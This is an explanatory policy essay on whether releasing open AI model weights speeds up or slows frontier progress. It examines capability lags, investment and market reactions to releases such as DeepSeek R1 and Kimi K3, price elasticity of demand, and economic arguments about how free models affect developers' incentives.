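# Do open model weights speed up or slow AI progress? The effects of hype, investment and wider use

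## What does it mean to say that open weights speed up or slow AI progress?

A modern AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The company that builds a model can keep the weights on its own servers or publish them for anyone to download. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have since published models that trail the best closed ones by only months. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether such releases lead to more powerful AI sooner. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement arises because they use "progress" and "effect" in more than one sense.

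### Weights, and what comes with them

A developer finds the weights by training, which starts from random values. The model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and after each batch the developer's software adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Running the finished model is a much smaller job. A computer passes the user's text through the weights, which no longer change, and produces a reply one fragment at a time. Fine-tuning falls between the two. Someone trains a finished model further on a small body of data, such as a law firm's contracts, and gets a specialised model without paying for the original training.

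People use closed models through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send text to the developer's servers and receive the reply. The developer can monitor use, ban a customer or withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer permanently loses this control when it publishes the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on private machines, remove its safeguards and share copies.

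Many writers call open-weight models "open source". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the term for publishing a model's weights and its architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together. Programmers tend to expect "open source" to include more. The blog post *Open weights are not open source* lists what developers usually hold back: the training data, the code that prepared it, the training code and the evaluation tools. Without these, nobody can rebuild the model. Fully open releases exist. SeaWolf-AI, which publishes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says its small model Aether-7B-5Attn comes with the data recipe, the training code, complete logs and intermediate checkpoints. The difference matters for the pace of AI because a rival trying to train a better model has more use for the training data and code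 than for the finished weights.

### The frontier, and the spread of what exists

Diffusion is the spread of existing AI capability to more users, firms and countries, while frontier progress is the rate at which the best systems improve, whether open or closed. An open-weight release can do a lot for diffusion without speeding up frontier progress. When a hospital installs a downloaded model that does what a closed one did six months earlier, one more institution has that capability, but the best AI systems have not improved.

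Ten years ago, it was less obvious that having an open model would not make someone a frontier developer. According to a footnote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), people who objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open assumed that AI would take the form of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with an open model could join the frontier. Instead, the frontier depends on training at enormous scale. The footnote's conclusion that people with the weights can use a model "but not improve upon it" is too strong if taken literally, since fine-tuners improve models for their own purposes all the time. But it is fair as a statement about cost, because someone who downloads one model still has to pay to train the next.

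### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models currently trail the best closed ones, so their release does not put the frontier itself in public hands. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google DeepMind's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months, or about 7 points. The difference between three months and four is too small to establish a trend, given that the uncertainty range for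 Kimi K2.6 alone runs from 148 to 159.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) computes this kind of lag as D − T, where D is the release date of the open model and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored as high. By that measure, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored 51 points on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because GPT-5.4 had reached that score in March. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. An open model can therefore have a short lag but a much lower score than the best closed model when closed models have just improved sharply.

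Newer figures, most of them from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running index of the organisation's findings, are longer.

| Published | Measured by | Capability | Lag of leading open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General (ECI) | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General (ECI) | 4 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | General (Artificial Analysis index) | 3.4 months |
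| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Open models appear closer to the frontier on general scores than on specialised tests. One possible reason is that general scores rely on well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found the same trend in both, but the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate the gap, according to the same analysis, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can make a model look worse than it is. If the factor of almost two also applied to Epoch's four months, which is a plausible guess,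 the true general lag would be seven or eight months, close to the figures for furniture and cyber.

The cyber results need the most careful interpretation. AISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step. GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the short tasks and got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, on the networks. The gap had narrowed, since AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in tests of models released from January to September 2025. But two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had meanwhile made some of the largest jumps that AISI has recorded, and its lag figure doesn't predict when an open model will make similar ones. AISI also warns against applying its result to other capabilities. The US Center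 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2 separately and judged that it was probably the strongest open model on cyber at its release, but still well below the best closed American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint evaluation by the two institutes, but it too remained far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

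Over a longer period, the gap has varied. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model, Llama 3 405B, took more than a year to match GPT-4, whereas DeepSeek-R1 came four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Astral Codex Ten puts the closed lead at about six months and says it has stayed there for several years, which is reasonable as an average but misses this variation.

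Most developers of the leading open models of 2026 are Chinese: Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and DeepSeek (V4). Google DeepMind released the smaller Gemma 4. These models are some months behind the frontier, but they are no longer curiosities. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that hardly anyone did paid work with DeepSeek-R1, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

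### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a start-up downloads Kimi K3 and fine-tunes it into a tool for designing chips, or a researcher studies the weights and finds a better way to arrange a model's layers. Both are direct effects of the release, because they come from what people build with the weights or learn from them.

An indirect effect comes from how people react to a release. An investor might put money into another AI company, or a rival might bring its next launch forward. A customer might cancel a subscription to a closed model, leaving its developer less to spend on a successor. Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness in AI development is the best-known treatment of that last possibility. None of these people needs to have downloaded the weights. Indirect effects are therefore hard to attribute to openness in particular, because a good closed model also makes headlines and frightens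 competitors.

### Compared with what?

Any claim that a release sped up AI compares what happened with a counterfactual, a world in which the release did not happen. For Llama, that could be a world where Meta never trained the model, or one where Meta trained it but sold access through an API instead. Only the API comparison isolates the effect of publishing the weights.

The effect of a release also depends on how soon someone else would have published an equally good model. Suppose developer A publishes a model on 1 March, and developer B would have published an equally good one on 1 May regardless. Whatever outsiders begin in March with A's model, they could have begun in May with B's, so A's release can bring later developments forward by two months at most. The real figure is probably much smaller, because frontier developers don't wait for an open model before continuing their research.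 If access to A's model made frontier research 5 per cent faster (an illustrative figure), two months of access would gain 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 months, or about three days.

This ceiling assumes that A's release doesn't change what anyone else does. If the release leads B to publish sooner, or an investor to pay for a data centre that nobody would otherwise have built, the effects can last beyond May. Such indirect effects are the most likely to exceed the ceiling and the hardest to measure.

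The ceiling also doesn't apply to the general practice of publishing weights. If all developers stopped, B's model would not arrive in May, and neither would the one after it. Ten releases might each shift progress by only a few days, because each had a substitute close behind, while the practice as a whole shifted it by far more than the sum of those days. So even if Llama made no difference, that would be weak evidence about what a ban on open weights would do. Inferring Llama's effect from the effect of a ban would be no more reliable.

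*Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues that open releases almost certainly lose money and depend on present conditions: overinvestment in AI, the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic, the prestige of openness and lax regulation. Its author doubts that a Chinese developer that overtook Claude and GPT would keep publishing its best weights. Meta has already changed course for one flagship model, Muse Spark (April 2026), which Epoch's data list as available only through an API. If the essay is right about overinvestment, plentiful investment helps cause open releases, so the fact that investment and releases have grown together does not establish that the releases attracted the investment.

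### Faster or slower, better or worse

In 2024 the LessWrong user d0themath wrote in the thread *d0themath's shortform* that they did not think publishing weights hastened AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), at least for the releases that had made people angry. They thought Meta and xAI, the developer of Grok, had no especially interesting insights into architecture or training for the weights to reveal. Another participant objected that publishing weights also publishes the architecture, which is true but helps a competitor only if the architecture is new.

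Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, agreed with d0themath about Llama and Grok. He wrote that there might be indirect effects, such as more hype and therefore more investment, but he thought they were small and was "not even sure about the sign". Another user asked how open releases could reduce hype, or how hype could delay AGI. Jenner replied that he had meant he was unsure whether the indirect effects were good or bad overall. More investment might be mildly bad, while more products and a more gradual arrival of very capable AI might be mildly good. He leaned towards releases speeding up progress, since he thought they probably increase hype and investment if anything.

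His remark expressed doubt about whether the consequences of open weights are welcome, though it could easily be quoted as doubt about whether open weights accelerate AI. The exchange is weak evidence on either question, because it consists of informed opinions from 2024 about particular models, and nobody offered a number. Elsewhere in the same shortform, d0themath complained that people who call a release a "capabilities advance" rarely estimate how many days or months it moves anything, even though time is the natural unit for such claims. In the same post, d0themath put the marginal advance from a new open model at zero, because such work builds on the public state of the art rather than the private one. A commenter accepted that for the frontier but said that the release might still be an advance for open models, with its own dangers.

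People can agree about whether open weights speed up AI progress and still disagree about whether that effect is good. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* lists "accelerating progress" among the advantages of openness, whereas Jenner counted extra investment as a mild harm. A release might slow the frontier by reducing closed developers' profits, yet leave the world worse off by giving more people access to hacking tools. Or it might speed up the frontier a little and still do good on balance, because much research on AI safety needs access to weights. From here on, "faster" and "slower" refer only to when the best AI systems reach a given level of capability, and "better" and "worse" refer to whether the consequences are desirable.

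## Do open releases bring more money into AI?

According to one common argument, open weights speed up AI by attracting money. A release makes headlines, and start-ups build products on the free model. Those products need computing power, so demand for chips and data centres grows. Investors then expect AI to keep growing, so they fund more chips and data centres. Some of their money is spent on training the next generation of models, which arrives sooner.

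Only that last step advances the frontier, but much of the money stays with companies that build apps, run existing models or make chips.

### From headlines to hardware

A release can attract enormous attention for reasons that have little to do with its weights. DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model on 25 December 2024 and released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Public attention peaked on 27 January, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). The same day, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, lost over half a trillion dollars of market value, as the analyst firm RedMonk notes in *How to Think About Open Weight Models*. By then, DeepSeek's phone app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US chart. Most members of the public therefore met R1 through an app, which DeepSeek could have offered without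 publishing the weights.

Publishing the weights more clearly affects who can sell the model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. OpenRouter had 27 companies running models for customers in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, and the newcomers mainly served open models. More than 20 hosts offered some of the same models. R1's licence lets a host sell access without paying DeepSeek, so the customer's money goes to the host and its suppliers of chips and electricity, and none of it has to reach a company that trains models.

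The apps themselves don't need a better model either. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write), found that roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's use. A start-up selling a roleplay app may do well with last year's model and have no reason to pay for the next one. Programmers, by contrast, tend to use models close to the frontier, so their spending gives developers more reason to improve the best systems.

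Spending on hardware could still help the frontier indirectly. If hosts buy more chips year after year, chipmakers have a reason to build more factories, and frontier developers can buy from those factories too. In the short run, though, extra demand for hosting could slow training, because the supply of chips is limited and a chip that is serving roleplay customers can't be used to train a model. Moonshot, for example, stopped taking new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it didn't have the capacity to serve them.

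### Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT

The start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which turns text into pictures, in August 2022. In October it announced raising $101 million. The same week, Jasper, which sold a writing tool built on OpenAI's closed GPT-3, announced raising $125 million. Investors were evidently excited about generative AI whether or not a company had published any weights. Stability spent part of its money on training more models, while Jasper spent its money mainly on an application.

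ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched that November without publishing weights, brought much more money into AI. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI that news reports put at $10 billion, about a hundred times what Stability had raised. Much of that money paid for the computing that OpenAI used to train frontier models. Nvidia's revenue rose from $7.2 billion in the quarter to April 2023 to $26 billion in the same quarter of 2024, according to the company's accounts.

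ChatGPT was useful to many more people than an image generator, so we can't use the comparison to judge whether open releases attract less money than closed ones. But it does show that we can't attribute all the money that follows a successful open model to its openness.

### What investors concluded from DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reported the loss before trading had ended, and *DeepSeek* (Nusca, 2025) called it the largest one-day loss of market value by any company in US history. The $600 billion was a fall in the value investors put on Nvidia's shares, not cash that Nvidia lost or AI projects that were cancelled.

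Investors were reacting mostly to DeepSeek's costs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at Italy's central bank, gives the figures. DeepSeek said training the base model cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs, and the later reinforcement learning cost about $294,000. Stanford's AI Index estimated training costs of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Analysts later questioned DeepSeek's cost figures, but in January investors took them as a sign that AI companies would need far fewer chips than they had planned to buy.

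The best-known market reaction to an open release went against the argument that releases bring in money, because investors expected a cheap model to reduce spending on AI hardware. Not everyone on Wall Street agreed. A day later, the headline of Confino (2025), *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, included the words "Market reaction is overdone".

The largest buyers of chips didn't cut their spending plans. Microsoft had said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year. On 24 January, after R1's release but before the crash, Meta announced capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025. Both kept to those plans when they reported results two days after the crash. In early February Alphabet announced about $75 billion for the year and Amazon about $100 billion. Each figure was well above the company's spending the year before.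 InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), summarising the Wall Street Journal, says that American technology shares soon recovered after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments worth billions.

These announcements are good evidence that R1 didn't stop the spending, but they do little to show that it caused any. Companies plan data centres long in advance, and Microsoft and Meta had published their figures before the shares fell. On 21 January, the day after R1's release, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle also announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years. They had almost certainly prepared it before R1 came out.

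Nvidia's later sales are more consistent with open releases having increased spending on AI. By Taboga's figures, its revenue in the quarter to April grew 69 per cent year on year to $44 billion in 2025, then 86 per cent to $82 billion in 2026. Growth had been far faster after ChatGPT, at about 260 per cent, but the $38 billion increase in 2026 was the largest of the three in dollars. A boost from cheap open models would produce that pattern, but so would reasoning models and agents, which use many more tokens per task and which closed developers were also selling.

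### Who gained when DeepSeek released R1?

Financial economists often use an event study to estimate how news affects companies. They predict how much a share's price would have moved on the relevant days, given how the market moved, and subtract that prediction from the actual movement. The difference is the abnormal return. If a share normally moves in line with the market and rises 3 per cent on a day when the market rises 1 per cent, its abnormal return is 2 per cent.

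*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) applied this method to the DeepSeek release, sorting American companies by their exposure to generative AI before the event. Companies with high exposure gained 1.2 per cent relative to those with low exposure, measured by cumulative abnormal returns over the event window. The effect was stronger among companies that were short of finance and among those with secrets to protect. The result for companies with secrets suggests that the open weights themselves mattered. A company that doesn't want to send confidential documents to an outside API can run a downloaded model on its own machines, which it couldn't do with a closed model, even a cheap one.

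Zhao's estimate concerns the value of companies that use AI. A higher share price for an insurer or a software firm doesn't fund frontier model training, though it may lead the firm to buy more AI services later. The estimate also rests on a single event in a week when investors had a lot of other news, so a modest difference between two groups of companies could partly reflect some other difference between them.

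*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. It ranks companies by how closely their shares had moved with a measure of AI use over the previous 13 weeks, and compares the top of the ranking with the bottom in the days around each release. On average, shares in the companies most tied to AI did better. This fits the view that new models in general raise investors' hopes, but the releases include both closed models and open ones, such as Llama 3, so the average doesn't show what publishing the weights adds.

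### Kimi K3 and a different set of losers

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Taboga compared share price changes around that launch with those in the DeepSeek crash, measuring each from the close on the first date shown to the close on the last.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
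| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | no data | −35.1% |

In January 2025, companies that sell chips took most of the losses. Shares in Amazon and Meta, which buy chips in enormous quantities, rose slightly, as we would expect if investors thought AI would soon need less hardware. In July 2026, the companies with the heaviest losses in the comparison were Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that also publish open weights.

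Taboga attributes this to price. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens and used a lot of them. Running all the tests in the Artificial Analysis index cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of 29 per cent, whereas R1 had undercut OpenAI's reasoning model by more than 90 per cent. Investors therefore had little reason to think that Kimi K3 had made AI much cheaper to produce. They had learned that there was one more good supplier, which was bad news for similar suppliers without a large cloud or advertising business to fall back on.

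If that is right, an open release can move money from one open developer to another without adding to the total. When its share price falls, a company such as Zhipu has to issue more new shares to raise the same amount, which makes its next training run harder to fund. Any extra money for Moonshot has to be weighed against this effect.

Taboga stresses that the figures don't isolate the effect of either release. Companies were reporting results in both periods, and in July 2026 semiconductor shares were also falling generally and investors were reacting to a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. These events could have made the losses larger or smaller.

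The timing of the sell-off also makes it harder to use Kimi K3 as evidence about open weights. Mint's *What to know about the Chinese AI models rattling US stocks* reported after the Friday sell-off that Moonshot planned to make the model fully open later in the month, so investors sold before anyone could download it. They may have been acting on Moonshot's promise to publish, but they already knew how the model performed and what it cost, and they would have learned much of the same from an equally good closed model from Beijing.

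Some of the larger figures from that week may be unreliable. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) repeats a market analyst's figure of $314 billion for the fall in estimated valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company was listed, so the figure can't be checked against share prices. Taboga found that futures linked to the two companies and traded on cryptocurrency exchanges fell 5.0 and 1.8 per cent. If each company was worth about $1 trillion, those falls would total less than $70 billion. The futures are thinly traded and may be a poor guide, but the gap is too large to accept the $314 billion figure without knowing how the analyst reached it.

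After Kimi K3, some investors sold Nvidia, while others bet that releases bring in money. ChinaTechNews reported that shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, a Chinese chipmaker, rose as much as 5.4 per cent on the following Monday because investors expected competition between AI developers to increase spending on infrastructure.

### Money for developers who publish weights

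An open release leads to more training most directly when investors fund its developer, or another company that promises to release open models. Reflection AI, an American start-up, raised $2 billion in October 2025 at a valuation of $8 billion. According to State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*, it described itself as America's open frontier lab and a Western answer to DeepSeek, and its backers included Nvidia and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. That pitch would have made little sense without DeepSeek's success, so DeepSeek's earlier open release plausibly directed money into training.

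It is harder to say whether the $2 billion was new money for AI, because the same investors might otherwise have backed a closed developer. Even if all $2 billion was new, it added little to what the industry was already spending. Amazon alone was planning to spend about fifty times as much in 2025. Nvidia also had an ordinary commercial reason to invest, since training large models takes many chips and some of the money probably goes back to Nvidia as sales. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suggests that Nvidia benefits when many separate companies train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips.

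DeepSeek is a stronger example. It grew out of a hedge fund and didn't raise outside money until June 2026, when it took in more than $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, according to Lenta.ru's *Новая китайская ИИ-модель обвалила котировки крупнейших мировых компаний* (2026). In the days after Kimi K3, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong stock market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, with annual recurring revenue of $300 million. At a hundred times revenue, investors would be paying mainly for what the company might build next.

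Unlike money for hosts and apps, this money can pay for training at companies close to the frontier. But DeepSeek and Moonshot are still behind, so more money will improve the best systems only if the two companies overtake the leaders, discover something the leaders can use, or push the leaders to move faster. It is also unclear how much of the money depended on their publishing weights. DeepSeek also became famous for its popular app and very low prices, and with those it might have raised billions even if its model had been closed.

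Much of the money behind open models comes from organisations with other reasons to pay. RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model". IBM can sell consulting around its models, Alibaba and Google can bring customers to their clouds, and the Chinese government supports developers through measures such as an $8 billion national AI fund. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, gave the sceptical view of a developer with no such other way to benefit: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." When a government or a chipmaker pays for a model because it already wants more AI, the spending comes before the release, so the release can't have caused it.

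### Does cheaper AI mean more spending?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Each engine needed less coal, but steam power became so much cheaper that people used far more of it. While investors were selling Nvidia shares in January 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote on X that the Jevons paradox had struck again. If he was right, a cheap open model should increase spending on AI, and the investors were wrong to sell.

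Whether spending rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If e is the same at every price, use is proportional to p^(−e), where p is the price. Spending is price times use, so it is proportional to p^(1−e).

If the price falls to a tenth of what it was, spending changes by a factor of 0.1^(1−e). At e = 1.3 that is 0.1^(−0.3), or about 2, so spending doubles. At e = 0.7 it is 0.1^(0.3), or about 0.5, so spending halves, even though people use five times as much AI. At e = 1 spending doesn't change.

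Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity e from 32,539 daily observations of open models on OpenRouter. Simply comparing prices with use is misleading because better models cost more and attract more customers. Controlling only for date, they got an elasticity of 0.55. Controlling for differences between models raised it to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, 1.11, compares hosts selling the same model on the same day and controls for how popular each host usually is for that model.

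With an estimated elasticity of 1.11, a tenfold fall in price would raise spending by 29 per cent. But the estimate's standard error of 0.22 gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.68 to 1.54, so the same fall in price could roughly halve spending or more than triple it.

The 1.11 estimate is also too high for this purpose because when one host cuts its price for a model, many of its new customers come from other hosts selling the identical model. The estimate counts them as extra demand, although total use of AI hasn't changed. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity for the whole market to be substantially smaller, and they read their results as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a blog analysis of similar data by whoisnnamdi, put the elasticity at almost exactly one and described price competition as zero-sum.

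The economists draw no conclusion about the long run, because companies need time to decide what to do with cheaper AI. Daily price changes at one host can't capture slower responses, such as a hospital redesigning its record-keeping two years later. Use has grown while prices have fallen. Taboga estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.5 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. Over those eighteen months, use of closed models from the four leading American developers grew almost fortyfold, even as their share of traffic fell from 64 to 23 per cent. Taboga calls the growth in demand for chips "Jevons paradox in practice".

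The figures don't fully support that conclusion. The growth in tokens on OpenRouter reflects better models and the arrival of customers who had previously bought AI elsewhere, as well as lower prices. If a new model can write working software and the old one couldn't, people will use it more even at the same price.

The timing of individual releases also provides little evidence that they set off surges in use. Demirer and colleagues marked major launches on a graph of total OpenRouter traffic and saw no unusual increases except around Grok Code Fast 1, a closed model from xAI. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study by one of the same economists, found that some launches mainly bring in new users. Others mostly take customers from existing models, so a release can win a large share of the market without much changing the trend in total use.

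How buyers spend their savings may matter more to the frontier than how many tokens they use. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid stayed fairly steady during 2025, at around $1 per million tokens for text sent and $2 to $4 for text received. As older capability became cheap, they moved to better models. A later version of the study, which asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, describes firms as using price declines "to purchase better, not just cheaper, AI". That demand gives developers a reason to keep improving their models. Most use was still of models well below the frontier. At the end of 2025, nine tenths of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on an intelligence index where the best scored above 0.7.

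Knowing the elasticity wouldn't be enough to work out where the money goes, because open weights can lower prices in a way that more efficient engines don't. Efficiency reduces the computing needed for each token, whereas competition between hosts reduces the profit on each token and leaves the computing unchanged. Suppose a developer charges $10 for tokens that take $1 of computing to produce, and rival hosts with an equally good open model drive the price down to $1. At e = 0.7, customers use five times as many tokens and their total spending falls from $10 to $5, but spending on computing rises from $1 to $5. At e = 1.3, customers use twenty times as many tokens and spend $20, all of which goes to computing. In both cases chipmakers and data centres gain, while the developer loses the $9 profit that could have paid for training its next model.

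## Does a free model reduce the reward for building a better one?

Competition from companies that host open models can take away profit that a closed developer would have spent on its next model. If open releases slow progress at the frontier, it is probably because they make a better model less profitable, so companies spend less on building one.

### Why developers need to capture some of the value

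Training a model is expensive, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Suppose a model would cost $1 billion to train and would be worth $5 billion to its users. A developer that captures 40 per cent of that value earns $2 billion, so it trains the model. If it can capture only 10 per cent, it would earn $500 million, so it doesn't, even though the model would be worth far more to users than it cost to train. Economists use the term appropriability for the share of an invention's value that the inventor captures.

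Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that monopoly profits, which keep prices high today, also give companies a reason to invent things. Twenty years later, Kenneth Arrow explained that companies without market power may do too little research because competitors can use an idea, once they know it, without paying for the work behind it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), applied these arguments to openness in AI, by which he mainly meant promptly publishing source code and ideas.

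Bostrom first considered a general rule, such as a law or a strong professional norm, that pushes every developer towards openness. A company planning research would then know that it couldn't charge much for the results, and it might cut its budget. He still expected companies to do some research, partly to keep their staff capable of using other people's discoveries. An inventor would also have the market to itself until competitors copied the idea, and some companies would own things that the idea made more valuable. In his example, a mining company that finds a way to reach difficult ore profits from its own deposits even if other mining companies copy the technique. Alibaba can similarly give away a model and earn money from the servers that run it.

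Openness would also save researchers from duplicating each other's work and negotiating over patents. Bostrom concluded that there might be no general answer to whether such a rule would speed up or slow technical progress. He added that a slight slowdown could still leave people better off, because existing AI would be cheaper and spread faster.

The incentives he listed are weaker for weights than for ideas. Competitors may need months to turn a published algorithm into a working product, but a hosting company can start selling access to downloaded weights within days. The inventor's head start therefore lasts only until it publishes the weights.

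### When one developer gives its model away

Bostrom thought that a voluntary release by one company was more likely to speed up progress than a general rule requiring release, because other developers could still keep theirs private. But he assumed that the company would otherwise have spent the lost money on consumption, with no effect on technology. That might be true of a rich donor, but it is less likely to be true of Moonshot, which could have spent extra API revenue on training.

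A free product can also take customers from companies that sell theirs. *Growth Effects Of Nonproprietary Innovation* (Saint-Paul, 2003) models an economy in which some people invent for profit while philanthropists give their inventions away. Customers pay only the production cost for a donated invention, but a monopoly price for a proprietary one. As donated inventions spread, inventing for profit becomes less attractive. Under some conditions, the economy loses more proprietary inventions than it gains donated ones, and total innovation falls in the long run.

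Kiema (2005), in *Open Source Products as Nonproprietary Innovations in Endogenous Growth Theory*, examined how far this result depends on Saint-Paul's assumptions. In the original model, growth comes from increasingly specialised products. Kiema let new products displace old ones, which is closer to what happens in AI, and the result still held. It reversed when research-sector employees made the free inventions in their spare time and enjoyed doing so, provided that research didn't need too much capital. That exception fits a programmer who contributes to Linux at weekends, but not frontier AI, where people train open models as their job and need thousands of expensive chips.

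Bostrom knew of Saint-Paul's result and still thought an open research funder would probably speed up progress, at least in theoretical work or improvements to processes. He made an exception for "a particular product that directly competes with commercial alternatives". A free model that can do much of Claude's coding work is such a product, so Bostrom's cautious optimism about voluntary openness doesn't apply to the best open-weight models. Neither Saint-Paul nor Kiema estimated anything for AI, so their work shows only that a free model could reduce total research.

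### How much does a closed developer lose?

Jessica Taylor (2024), in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, works out what an open model does to the revenue of a single closed developer. Let f(x) be the value per day, to one customer, of a model that cost x to train. The best open model cost x, and customers can use it for nothing. The closed developer has a better model, which cost y. A customer who can get f(x) for free will pay at most the difference, f(y) − f(x), for the closed model. With n identical customers over m days, the developer's revenue is

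nm(f(y) − f(x)).

A better open model reduces this revenue. But suppose the developer is deciding whether to upgrade to a still better model that costs z. Its gain in revenue from upgrading is

nm(f(z) − f(x)) − nm(f(y) − f(x)) = nm(f(z) − f(y)).

The open model reduces the developer's revenue by the same amount with or without the upgrade, so it drops out of the formula and doesn't affect the developer's decision.

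This is no longer true if the open model overtakes the developer's current one. Suppose there is one customer for 100 days, with an open model worth $2 a day, a closed model worth $5 and an upgrade worth $9. The developer earns 100 × 3 = $300 if it keeps its current model and 100 × 7 = $700 if it upgrades. Now suppose the open model improves after day 40 and is worth $6 a day. From then on, the customer won't pay for the old closed model, and the upgraded one is worth only $3 a day more than the open model.

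| | Open model stays at $2 | Open model rises to $6 after day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from keeping the current model | $300 | 40 × 3 = $120 |
| Revenue from upgrading | $700 | 40 × 7 + 60 × 3 = $460 |
| Gain from upgrading | $400 | $340 |

The gain falls by only $60, because the open model is worth $1 a day more than the old closed one for 60 days. If the open model's value had stopped at $5, the gain would still have been $400. Leading developers usually replace their models before an open one catches up. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the month after GPT-5.4, while open models trail by several months. On Taylor's assumptions, open models have so far done little to reduce the leaders' gain from each upgrade.

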